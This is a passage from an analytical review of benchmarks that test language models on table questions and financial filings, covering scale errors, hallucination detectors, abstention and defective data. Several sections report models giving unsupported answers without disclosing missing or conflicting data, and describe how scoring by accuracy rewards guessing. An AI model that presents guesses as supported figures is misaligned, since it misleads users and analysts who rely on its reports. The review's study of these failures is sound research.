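| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 40.9 | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 35.6 | 27.1 | 35.7 | 54.1 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 19.7 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 0 of 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest published overall score, 95.6%, but this is inconsistent with its scores on the four types. Weighting those scores by the number of blanks of each type, and counting the 20 unlabelled blanks as wrong, gives 92.2%. The same calculation matches the published overall score to within about a tenth of a point for the other 15 models, so one of Claude Sonnet 4's figures is presumably a mistake. The most likely error is its comparative score of 82.6%, since a score of about 95.7% would fit the rest of the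 row. If the overall score is wrong instead, Claude's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro almost disappears.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on numbers alone, at 97.8%, but lost about six points on answers that had the right number with a wrong or missing unit. Some of these errors may be real confusions, such as between dollars and per cent, but others may only be missing dollar signs, which would hardly mislead anyone.

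Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls systematically as questions require more calculation. The pilot split supports this, since all 16 models did worse on comparative calculations than on lookups. But in the main split, half of the models did better on bivariate calculations than on lookups, some by a wide margin. One likely reason is that the answers to bivariate calculations are often ratios or percentages, so models can't get them wrong by leaving out a scale word such as "million".

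There are too few multivariate blanks, which require the most complex calculations, to give a reliable failure rate. Zhang and colleagues describe a failure rate of 10 to 20% for the two best models, but that is one wrong answer out of ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two for Claude Sonnet 4. When the eight multivariate blanks of the pilot split are added, Gemini answers 15 of 18 correctly, Claude 11 and GPT-4.1 6. Gemini is probably better at these calculations than GPT-4.1, but the sample doesn't support much more than that.

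In FAITH, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.6% overall and got eight of the ten multivariate blanks right. The scores near zero on those blanks came from weaker models. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) misreports these results, citing FAITH as showing that top models fall from 95.6% on simple lookups to near 0% on multivariate calculations.

### The missing "million"

A scale error has the right digits but the wrong magnitude, like the "$65" for East's revenue. Serialisation makes this mistake easy, because the words "in millions" may appear in a caption many lines before the cell.

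Zhang and colleagues found scale errors to be among the most significant recurring errors. They calculate that correcting them in Llama 3.3 70B's answers would raise the model's "value accuracy" from 37.0% to 57.7%. In their results table, however, 37.0% is the model's overall accuracy, which requires both the right number and the right unit. Its value accuracy, the share of correct numbers, is 40.9%. The 57.7% is very likely value accuracy too, because only 42.5% of the answers had the right unit, and overall accuracy could not exceed that unless the correction also filled in missing dollar signs. The gain would then be 16.8 points, from 40.9% to 57.7%, instead of 20.7. With either starting figure, scale errors account for roughly three in ten of the model's failures.

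It is less certain that the model misunderstood the scale. On the pilot split, Llama 3.3 70B restored 57.0% of the numbers, almost exactly its corrected score on the main split, and 95.3% of its answers had the right unit. The overall score of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B moved in the opposite direction, from 27.0% on the pilot split to 47.5% on the main one. These swings seem to reflect changes in how the models wrote their answers more than in how well they read tables. If so, some of what FAITH counts as hallucination in the weaker models is a failure to write "$" and "million" beside a number they had found.

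Errors of scale can do harm. A person who reads that a company earned "$150" will notice the mistake, but a program may pass the figure on to a spreadsheet without flagging it. Confusing thousands with millions is worse, because both amounts can look plausible for a medium-sized company.

Scale errors are among the easier errors to check for. A program can read the scale from the table's heading, multiply the cell by it, and compare the result with the answer. This method does not work if the heading is missing or if one table mixes scales, such as revenue in millions of dollars and earnings per share in dollars.

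### The shopping centre and its mortgage

Calculation errors are harder to catch because every number in the working may be right. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a company's report describes how one of its funds, Fund V, bought 90% of a venture for an amount that is hidden in the example, $20.2 million. The venture then bought Mohawk Commons, a shopping centre in New York State, for $62.1 million. A table elsewhere in the report lists the company's share of the property as 18.1% and its share of the mortgage as $7.2 million.

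To find it, a model has to infer that the venture borrowed part of the price, so its owners paid only the rest. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

```
Whole mortgage:         7.2 / 0.181  = 39.8
Paid by the owners:     62.1 - 39.8  = 22.3
Fund V's 90% of that:   22.3 x 0.9   = 20.1
```

Gemini 2.5 Pro followed this route and was the only model to get the right answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price, 62.1 × 0.9, and answered $55.9 million, nearly three times the right amount. Both inputs appear in the sentence and the multiplication is correct, so checking the numbers against their source or redoing the calculation would not reveal the error. Having the model write code prevents arithmetic slips but would give the same wrong answer. To catch the error, a checker has to know that property buyers usually borrow, and then look for the loan.

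The example also shows a weakness in the scoring. The steps above give 20.1, not 20.2. Gemini's working, as Zhang and colleagues report it, uses 39.7 for the mortgage, although 7.2 divided by 0.181 is 39.78. Using 39.7 makes the owners' part 22.4 and the final answer 20.2. A model that did the division exactly would have answered 20.1, and the scorer would have marked it wrong because both answers are given to a tenth of a million and they differ.

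The table isn't precise enough to show which of the two is right, because the mortgage share, the ownership share and the price are all rounded. The true amount could be anywhere from about $19.7 million to $20.5 million, so strictly this blank fails the answerability condition at the precision required for scoring. A tolerance of one or two per cent on chained calculations would solve the problem.

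### Models that choose their own exam

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to select the main split and were then tested on it. This probably favoured them, because a figure that one of them couldn't find a way to derive was likely to be voted out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove the hardest cases and make the test too easy.

In their pilot study, at least two financial experts labelled each of 1,124 numbers, and the three models then voted on the same numbers. The models unanimously accepted 287, of which the experts considered 276 answerable. They disagreed on another 23 that the experts considered answerable and unanimously rejected one. The filter would have lost these 24 of the 300 answerable numbers, or 8%, and they are likely to be harder than average.

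The 11 bad blanks among those accepted (3.8%) matter at least as much. If the same share holds in the main split, about 90 of its 2,406 blanks can't be derived from the material, and a model that got everything else right would score around 96%. Zhang and colleagues treat the 4 to 8% error rate of the two best models as a serious concern for finance, but on the main split, a good part of that error could come from bad blanks in the benchmark.

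The pilot split avoids this problem because experts approved every blank in it. Of the three voting models, Gemini scored 95.0% on the pilot split, Claude 93.0% and GPT-4.1 89.7%, compared with 91.9%, 95.6% and 89.2% on the main split. These scores show no sign that the models gained a large advantage from having chosen the questions, and the models clearly made real errors. However, the pilot split covers only nine companies.

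FAITH's headline score also combines different kinds of error. A missing dollar sign, a missing "million", the neglected mortgage and a difference of 0.1 in the last digit each count as one intrinsic hallucination, although they need different checks.

### Detecting wrong answers about long filings

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models detect hallucinated answers to questions about financial filings. Each item consists of a question, a passage from a filing and an answer, and the model has to decide whether the answer is correct or hallucinated.

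*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how Ji and colleagues made the benchmark. They cut passages of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) from four kinds of SEC filing, including annual reports and the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders before a vote. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a faithful and a hallucinated answer for each question, and human experts validated a subset. Ji and colleagues then added real text from filings to each passage, up to a total of 30,000 tokens, with the passage at the beginning, middle or end.

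Detection got worse as the documents grew. Models that had not been fine-tuned struggled badly with the long ones, while fine-tuning open models on PHANTOM's own data improved them substantially. The scores on short passages come second-hand from a blog post about accounting software by Thrift (2026), *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*. It reports an F1 of 0.916 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.882 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers, and 0.848 for the version that doesn't. Qwen2.5-7B was only slightly better than guessing. Llama's top score means little, because the same model had written the answers.

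All of these scores may partly reflect answer length. Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while more than half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. A detector that ignored the document and flagged every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the hallucinations and wrongly flag fewer than half of the faithful answers, for a precision of at least 67% and an F1 of at least 0.80. If answers about the short passages have similar lengths, the best models in Thrift's account beat this detector by about a tenth. This doesn't prove that the models used length as a clue, but a high score on PHANTOM doesn't rule it out.

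PHANTOM is also less informative about tables than its subject suggests. About three in ten of the hallucinated answers contain no digits. Ji and colleagues classify 81.3% of the hallucinations as misrepresentations of the source, a category that can include both wrong figures and distorted descriptions of company policy.

Chen and colleagues tested which errors a detector misses by generating nine kinds of new wrong answers for 454 of the questions and confirming in a separate step that they were wrong. The detector, a prompted language model, missed 6.8% of the answers with an altered number and 11.1% of those with a wrong date or period. It missed 38.2% of the reasoning errors and 46.8% of the answers written in PHANTOM's original style. This fits the shopping centre example, where a swapped number visibly conflicts with the source, unlike a bad inference. The detector also missed thorough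 rewrites more often than small edits. Document length made no difference, unlike in Ji and colleagues' findings.

Chen and colleagues then wrote a new prompt that has the detector classify an answer as hallucinated or not before identifying the type of error. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6%. But 3,654 of the 4,085 usable answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer as hallucinated would have been 89.4% accurate, well above the original detector. The new prompt also includes the correct answer, an unrealistic advantage that Yang and colleagues' judge also had.

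Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *FinReflectKG -- HalluBench*, studied systems that answer questions about 10-Ks using a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as linked pairs. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, incorrect entries in the database sharply reduced the performance of most hallucination detectors, and language models acting as judges gave the database more weight than the text of the filing. Anyone who gives a judge extracted figures should therefore check the extraction too.

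### Totals that don't add up

Sometimes a wrong figure can be detected without an outside answer because it conflicts with other figures in the table, as 128 for the North did with the column's total. In *SEC-FinTables*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models detect such errors. Their benchmark has 103,395 tables, some unchanged from real filings and others with errors the researchers inserted, and labels mark the cells at fault. They divided the task into smaller ones to see where models go wrong, and found that both proprietary and open models had "only partial competence".

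Panda's *FINVERBENCH* is more detailed and tests newer models. It uses the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 S&P 500 companies. Panda made altered versions by changing one figure by 0.5% to 20%, or slightly more, so that, for example, net income no longer matched between two statements. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged 43 clean sets of statements and 62 altered ones.

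Nine of the fourteen flagged 95 to 100% of the clean statements as wrong. They also caught the errors, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Flagging all 105 sets gives an F1 of 0.74.

The cause seems to lie partly in the task. The statements show only some of each company's line items, and the prompt listed simplified relations to check. If a statement includes capital expenditure but not acquisitions, the visible items won't add up to the cash spent on investing, even if the statement is correct. A conventional program had the same problem. When it checked 15 relations that were certain to hold, it raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of the errors in the full collection. When it checked 30 relations, it caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. A human accountant would know that some items were missing, and a language model could in principle account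 for this too. Panda wrote another prompt that warns models not to assume the visible items are complete, but left a systematic comparison for later.

One model caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms on the 43 clean cases, though with so few clean cases its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%. Its perfect recall depended on telltale decimals. Changing a figure by a percentage often produced values such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures as a company would, the same model caught 49 of the 62 errors (79.0%).

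The earlier *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found, contrary to Panda's result, that models rarely mistook error-free statements for faulty ones, and therefore concluded that they were safe as a first step in auditing. The models were much worse at identifying the faulty entry and correcting the table. The two results probably differ more because of the prompts and the completeness of the tables than because of the models, since the later models are the stronger ones. Running such a checker on statements known to be clean before using it would show how often it raises false alarms.

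### Wrong figures in professional work

Regulators have addressed the problem mostly in general terms. In December 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published an information paper on managing the risks of AI models. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a call for risk management suited to advanced AI, and add that systematic ways of measuring hallucinations in finance are still largely undeveloped.

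People who prepare accounts often treat a misstatement of less than 5% as probably too small to matter. Panda cites a 1999 SEC staff bulletin cautioning that no numerical threshold can decide this alone. Size is still a reasonable place to start when judging a model's errors, but most benchmarks ignore it. In FAITH, $20.1 million and $55.9 million are equally wrong answers to the Mohawk Commons question, although the first is off by 0.5% and the second by 177%.

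There is little good evidence on how often wrong figures from AI reach clients. *False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that even the world's largest accounting firms haven't got hallucinations under control. Macabacus, which sells software for preparing financial models and presentations and so has a commercial interest in the result, surveyed its own users in 2026. Of the respondents, 62% believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, and 46% of these chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed" (Randall, 2026). The InvestmentNews headline, *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, overstates this result by presenting beliefs as fact and leaving out internal decision-makers. The answers are guesses about errors that nobody identified, and they cover every kind of AI mistake, not just wrong figures.

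Some 85% of the survey's respondents said they spend at least half an hour reviewing AI-generated models and other material before it goes to a client. By comparison, experts interviewed for Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* said that reviewing only the tables in one company's annual report takes about four hours. Kensho, which belongs to the financial data company S&P Global, found that the best language models could detect over 60% of the inconsistencies in complex documents, including some that the documents' writers had missed. A language model is therefore worth running before a human review but can't replace one.

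## Questions the table cannot answer, and tables that contain errors

FAITH excluded hidden figures that appeared impossible to recover from the tables. People who ask questions about their own spreadsheets don't filter them this way. The figure they want may be missing, listed twice with different values, or wrong. A model that answers anyway can do every later step correctly and still produce an unsupported number.

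### Absent, conflicting and wrong values

Suppose the revenue table is missing the South's 2025 revenue, and someone asks for the average revenue per region that year. The model can use the Total row to calculate the missing figure (279 − 138 − 65 = 76) and then the average, which is $93 million. A good response does this and mentions the blank. If the Total row is missing too, the model should abstain, either by declining to answer or by asking for the missing figure. It can still give the average of the other two regions if it says that the number covers only those two.

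Suppose the table has two rows for the South, one with 76 and one with 67. The Total row suggests that 76 is correct. Without that row, the model has no grounds for choosing, so it should show both figures and ask which is correct. Picking the upper row or averaging the two would be a guess.

A wrong value is harder to notice than a missing one, because there may be nothing else in the table that contradicts it. If the South's revenue goes from 80 to 7,600 in a year, 7,600 is probably a typo. The model should correct the value if the rest of the table determines it. Otherwise, it should leave the row out or ask the user. In either case, it should disclose what it did, because the odd value may be right, for example if the company bought a very large competitor there.

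A blank cell is harder to interpret when it might mean zero. Suppose the table has no Total row and the East's 2024 cell is empty. The East may have opened in 2025 and had no earlier revenue, or nobody may have sent in the figure. If the blank means zero, the three regions averaged $66.7 million in 2024 and their total revenue was exactly $200 million. If it means "unknown", we know only that the other two averaged $100 million and that the total was at least $200 million. The East's growth rate can't be calculated either way. Context often helps. Accounts may leave an item blank when it is zero, while a blank blood pressure in a patient's record almost certainly means that nobody took it. If the context doesn't help and the answer depends on what the blank means, the model should state its assumption or ask.

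Each test question needs one correct answer, and three papers treat blank cells differently when setting it. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires a refusal when a necessary value is blank, and excludes blanks that could legitimately mean zero. In *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model should recover the value from the rest of the table or else drop the row. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) calculates the correct answer as if the blank were zero.

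These rules can contradict each other. One TrustDABench file lists 21 suppliers, one of them with a blank transaction amount, and the question asks for the average amount. A Gemini model averaged the other 20, which counts as a failure on TrustDABench but would be correct under RADAR's rules. A model that always drops incomplete rows would therefore seem careful on RADAR but not on TrustDABench.

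### Testing whether models decline

Shi and colleagues began with answerable questions about spreadsheets and CSV files from two existing collections, AIDABench-QA and DABench. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a suitable alteration for each, and another model, Kimi-K3, edited the files. A program checked that the edits followed the rules, and GPT-5.4 then judged whether the question still had an answer. The published prompt for the unanswerable items gives GPT-5.4 the plan for the alteration, the expected refusal and a summary of the edits. These could easily have influenced its judgment, although the paper describes the check as blind, so the human check that followed matters more. Ten experts divided the items among themselves and kept an item only if at least 90% of the votes on it called it valid. About 86% passed, leaving 2,340.

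In 1,205 of these, which test what the paper calls reliability, the alteration makes the question unanswerable, and the correct response is to report that. In some items, the editing model deleted a column, a file or labels such as sheet names, or blanked out values. In others, it added a contradictory value or gave two different columns the same header.

The other 1,135 items test robustness, meaning whether the model still finds the correct answer after an alteration that leaves that answer unchanged. The editing model shuffled rows, renamed headers, converted units, spread a table over several sheets, or added columns and rows that the question doesn't need.

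A judge model gave each response to an unanswerable question 1 point for a full refusal with the right reason, half a point for recognising the problem but giving a result anyway, and 0 otherwise. The table combines the two collections, weighted by number of items. The last column shows how often a model's correct answer became wrong after a change that should not have affected it, averaged over the collections. All figures are percentages.

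| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 68.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.6 | 6.6 | 81.7 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 81.8 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3 | 7.6 | 84.1 | 13.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 87.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 4.5 | 90.9 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.0 | 2.5 | 91.5 | 37.0 |
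| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7 | 4.5 | 91.8 | 16.8 |

Across the eight models, about 85% of the responses contained no valid refusal. On AIDABench-QA, 74.8% of these responses gave an unsupported answer without warning. In the rest, the model either recognised that information was missing but answered anyway, or never produced a usable answer.

The models handled conflicts far worse than gaps, earning 0.5% of the available points when information conflicted and 16.5% when it was missing. Their tools may be part of the reason. In one file, the editing model renamed a column of partial scores "Total Score", so two columns had that name. When pandas, a Python library for handling tables, loads such a file, it renames the second column "Total Score.1". GPT-5.5 compared the two columns and found that they differed in 399 rows, but used the one without the suffix because it was "explicitly named" Total Score.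 It reported that 58.48% of staff were high performers, while the other column gives 69.79%.

Other models gave answers even though the data they needed was missing. When the Total Score column was missing, a Gemini model averaged four partial scores instead, on the grounds that their scale also ended at 5. Qwen3.6 27B was asked to count the people who appeared in two lists. It identified that one list was missing but still answered "0". A model may also make up an answer when its program fails to load a file.

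The scoring is a little harsh in places. A response that reported both percentages and asked which column was meant would probably earn only half a point, although many users would find it the most helpful reply. In another item, the editing model added one contradictory reading to a series of about 850 carbon dioxide measurements, and a response was expected to stop before fitting a line. An analyst might reasonably fit the line with and without the suspect reading and report both results. But harsh scoring accounts for few of the failures, since most responses mentioned no problem.

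GPT-5.5 was the best at declining but only sixth of the eight at keeping its right answers, so being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other. Of the harmless alterations, adding rows marked as something other than real observations, such as summaries or samples, made every model lose the most right answers. The Total row in the revenue table poses the same problem. Some of the lost answers may be due to chance, because the measure covers only questions that a model got right the first time, and it would get some of those wrong on a second attempt even if the table were unaltered.

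### Errors that a careful analyst can handle

In RADAR, every question has an answer, but only for a model that deals with the bad data first. Gu and colleagues had data science experts collect clean tables and write programs that insert five kinds of defect:

- missing data, such as an empty distance in a list of taxi rides
- bad values, such as −1 or "TEST" in place of a fare
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220 beats per minute
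- inconsistent formatting, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "weight = 22" in another
- inconsistent logic, such as a ride that ends before it starts.

The defects affect at most a tenth of the rows, and calculating without handling them gives a wrong result or no result. The programs also produce a corrected table for each defect and compute the right answer from it. For example, a missing body mass index can be recovered from height and weight, while a ride with a negative fare has to be removed. The full benchmark has 2,980 items based on 53 questions. Gu and colleagues ran their main comparison on 313 of the items, with tables of about 8,000 tokens, and told the models in the prompt to look for all five defects.

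These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for three of the nine models, all from 2025:

| Model and route | Clean | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, reading | 83.0 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 73.6 | 32.1 |
| o4-mini, code | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 71.7 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 47.9 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
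| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1, reading | 17.0 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |

The paper's introduction reports a 59% drop for o4-mini from clean to defective tables, but that figure is for inconsistent logic, the worst of the five defect types. Averaged over all five, o4-mini with code scored about 62%, a drop of 38 points.

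With code, GPT-4.1 was almost perfect on clean tables but still wrong on most defective ones. Gu and colleagues found that models with code often applied a standard routine, such as deleting every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. Consistent with this, o4-mini with code got 67.6% right when the correct treatment was to drop rows, but 44.8% when it had to work out a value from other cells. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 66.7% and 31.4%.

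### Where the faulty rows are

A model can fail on RADAR because it doesn't find the errors or because it mishandles them. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind FAITH, separated these two causes in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*. Human reviewers went through 154 of the 313 items, marked the cells that were both wrong and relevant to the question, and decided whether the table supported a correction or the row had to be removed.

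The researchers then moved the faulty rows to different positions in 60 of the tables. None of the questions depended on row order, so the right answers stayed the same. Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini had to list the rows with relevant errors, and a trial counted as a success only if the list included all of them.

When the models read the table directly, they did better with the faulty rows in the last fifth of the table than in the first. Success rose from 61.1% to 72.8% for Qwen Plus, from 47.8% to 59.4% for MiniMax and from 43.9% to 60.6% for GPT-5 Mini. Much of the difference had already appeared by the second fifth, so the models seem to have most trouble with errors at the start of the table. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had found that when models looked up cells by row and column number, the first and last rows were easiest. Models may miss early errors because they process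 text in order, and an odd value is harder to recognise before the rest of the column has appeared.

Spreading the faulty rows out instead of grouping them, with their average position held constant, also cut success by 16.2 points for Qwen Plus, 9.6 for MiniMax and 7.9 for GPT-5 Mini. The average share of faulty rows that Qwen Plus found fell less, from 81.8% to 77.0%, so it was mostly missing a row or two that it would otherwise have caught, though even that can make a total wrong.

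When the models could inspect the table with code, the effects of position and spacing were smaller, and all were compatible with zero. A program that searches a column for blanks can find them wherever they are.

In a further test, two smaller Qwen models read 41 tables from another collection, WikiSQL, each with three values blanked out. Spacing had an even larger effect in this test. Success fell from 80.5% to 48.0% for one model and from 64.2% to 35.0% for the other. The effect of position was less regular.

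### Why pointing out the errors isn't enough

In a second experiment, the same three models answered the questions using three versions of each of the 154 tables. The first was the original. The second had a marker around every relevant error, with an instruction to correct the value if the table supported a correction and otherwise to exclude the row. The third already included the reviewers' repairs. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

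| Model and route | Original | Marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus, reading | 16.2 | 18.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen Plus, code | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, reading | 35.7 | 31.8 | 67.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, code | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini, reading | 18.8 | 22.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini, code | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

When models used code, their accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on tables whose errors had been repaired than on tables whose errors were only marked. The gains from marking alone were small enough to be chance. The models got nearly everything right on repaired tables, so they could do the calculations but mishandled values they had been told were wrong. Without code, Qwen Plus and GPT-5 Mini got most answers wrong even on repaired tables, so reading and arithmetic also limit accuracy there.

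The gap may somewhat overstate how poor the models' judgement is. The markers put extra text inside cells that should hold numbers, so a program has to strip it out before calculating. The scoring also accepts only the answer that follows from the reviewers' decisions, so a model that dropped a row the reviewers had corrected would usually fail, even if it disclosed the omission.

### Inspecting shuffled copies

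Zhang and colleagues based a remedy on the two findings. The model reads five copies of the table, each with its rows in a different random order, and lists suspect rows in each. A faulty row at the top of one copy will probably be lower down in another. A program merges the lists. The model then gets the original table, the merged list and detailed instructions, and uses code to check each suspect row. It can correct the value, drop the row or leave the row unchanged before answering.

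Each model was more accurate across all 313 items than when it used code in the ordinary way. The gain was 18.5 points for MiniMax, 10.9 for Qwen Plus, 8.3 for GLM-4.5-Air, 8.0 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 3.8 for GPT-5 Mini, though GPT-5 Mini's gain could be due to chance.

Qwen Plus's accuracy was 54.0% with code alone and 57.5% with the detailed instructions but no list of suspects. Accuracy rose to 60.7% with five inspections of the table in its original order, and to 64.9% with five shuffled inspections. Shuffling clearly helped the model find errors, because the share of tables in which it found every faulty row rose from 58.9% to 78.7%. The resulting 4.2-point gain in final-answer accuracy is less certain. Even when the shuffled inspections found every faulty row in a table, more than a third of the final answers were wrong.

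Each question takes five extra readings of the whole table and a round of repairs before the model starts on its answer. The inspections also raise false alarms, and Qwen Plus flagged at least one row in 10 of the 13 reviewed tables that had no relevant error. The later check seems to stop most of these from causing wrong answers, since the model still answered 49 of the 53 questions about clean tables correctly. The extra readings may be worthwhile for a monthly report. For a quick question about a small table, a program that lists blanks, duplicates and impossible values would take less computation, although it would miss errors that can only be recognized from context.

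### Blanks, duplicates and shuffled columns

Wolff and Hulsebos tested smaller models from 2024 on tables in which they had removed one cell needed to answer the question, duplicated some rows, or shuffled the columns. They recorded whether each answer was correct and whether it mentioned the defect.

When a table had a missing cell, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on sums fell from 16% to 8%, while Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on simple lookups rose from 29% to 43%. The rise doesn't show that Qwen2.5 read tables better, because it sometimes refused to answer when the cell it had to look up was blank, and the judge model counted a refusal as correct. The two models mentioned the missing value in 44% to 60% of their responses.

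The models mentioned duplicates much less often, in only 6% to 27% of responses on sums and averages over tables with copied rows. Llama's accuracy on sums fell from 41% to 20%, as one would expect if it added the copies in. Qwen2.5's held steady on sums but fell from 36% to 20% on averages. The duplicates resemble the conflicts in TrustDABench, where every cell was also filled.

Shuffling the columns did less harm. Wolff and Hulsebos call the effect small in most cases, though Llama lost 11 points on sums. The lookup scores in that test are probably mislabelled, because the baselines of 50% and 42% don't match the 76% and 66% in the paper's full results but are close to the scores for a different task, finding the top entry in a column.

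### Scoring an answer written in sentences

A response that mentions a gap or a duplicate in the table runs to several sentences, while the reference answer may be a single number. Two common automatic measures are SacreBLEU, which counts the word sequences two texts share, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of their meaning. Neither works here, because the number that decides whether the answer is right is a tiny part of the response.

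In one of Wolff and Hulsebos's examples, the question is about the population of a Canadian city, and the reference answer is 1,375. A correct response got a BERTScore of 0.83, and an incorrect response of 45,000 got 0.81. In another example, about the age of a football team, the wrong answer scored higher than the right one on both measures. Wolff and Hulsebos repeated the comparison on 350 generated answers, half of them deliberately wrong. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

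A judge model did far better. Qwen2.5 32B received the question, the response and the reference answer, and judged whether the response matched the reference. It accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and rejected 99.2% of the wrong ones. This task was easy because the model only had to compare two answers, so the result supports using judges to grade benchmarks, but not to catch wrong answers in use.

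The format of the question also affects accuracy. An earlier evaluation of Qwen2.5 7B used multiple-choice questions. When Wolff and Hulsebos asked for open answers on tables of the same size, accuracy was about 30 points lower for averages and 60 points lower for subtractions. Multiple-choice options include the right answer, so a model can pick it by elimination or luck.

### Why a model would guess

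Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because the usual scoring makes guessing the best policy. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. Answering then earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever *p* is above 0.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with 0 for "I don't know". Answering is then worthwhile only if

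*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which would match a threshold of two thirds.) If the two Total Score columns in the file are equally likely to be the right one, picking one at random earns half a point on average under ordinary scoring. Under this rule it loses one point on average, so asking becomes the better choice.

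Most benchmarks give a model no credit for saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, and nine gave none. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading scale may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), a later version of the paper published in *Nature* in May 2026, makes the same case against scoring by accuracy alone. Most tests on tables also give no credit for abstaining. WikiTableQuestions and RADAR, for example, count an abstention as a wrong answer.

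Training can create the same incentive. Developers often train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. The model is then rewarded more for a plausible invention than for admitting that it doesn't know. Table-R1-Zero-7B was trained with a reward for correct answers to table questions, so it would have gained nothing by abstaining.

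The argument establishes that guessing is rewarded, but not how much of the observed guessing comes from that incentive. TrustDABench suggests that something else is involved. The incentive to guess is the same when two columns share a name as when the needed column is missing, yet the eight models almost never declined in the first case and sometimes did in the second. At least part of the difference must come from what the models notice or what they treat as a problem. Shi and colleagues report that warning models in the prompt about possible defects raised their scores significantly, but the scores stayed low. Penalties for wrong answers should make a model more willing to decline when it has doubts, but they won't help with conflicts it hasn't noticed unless training on such cases also teaches it to check for them.

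## Figures that come from the model's memory instead of the table

When a model can't find a figure in a table, or doesn't read the table carefully, it can state a fact it learned in training as if it had read it in a cell.

Suppose a table of American counties lists the area of Maricopa County, Arizona, as 9,224 square miles, and someone asks a model for that area. The model can answer 9,224 by reading the cell, or by reproducing the figure from its training data without using the table. Either way, a grader marks the answer correct, as does a checker that compares it with the cell. Neither answer is a hallucination under the usual definitions, since the figure is true and the table supports it.

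Answering from memory causes errors when the memory and the table disagree. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, point out that the values in a database may be private, recently updated or hypothetical, as when an analyst changes some figures to see what would follow. A remembered figure that contradicts the table counts as an intrinsic hallucination, even if it is true of the world. A model that does well on familiar tables by remembering them may therefore do badly on a company's own tables.

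### Removing the table, or changing it

Researchers can measure what memory contributes by removing the table and asking the same questions. *FREB-TQA* (2024), a benchmark of how well systems cope with altered tables, includes this test for reasoning questions. On WikiTableQuestions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 42.1% of them correctly with the table and 7.0% when a single cell reading "None" replaced it. On questions about financial tables, its accuracy fell from 36.2% to zero, presumably because there was less to remember about the accounts of ordinary companies.

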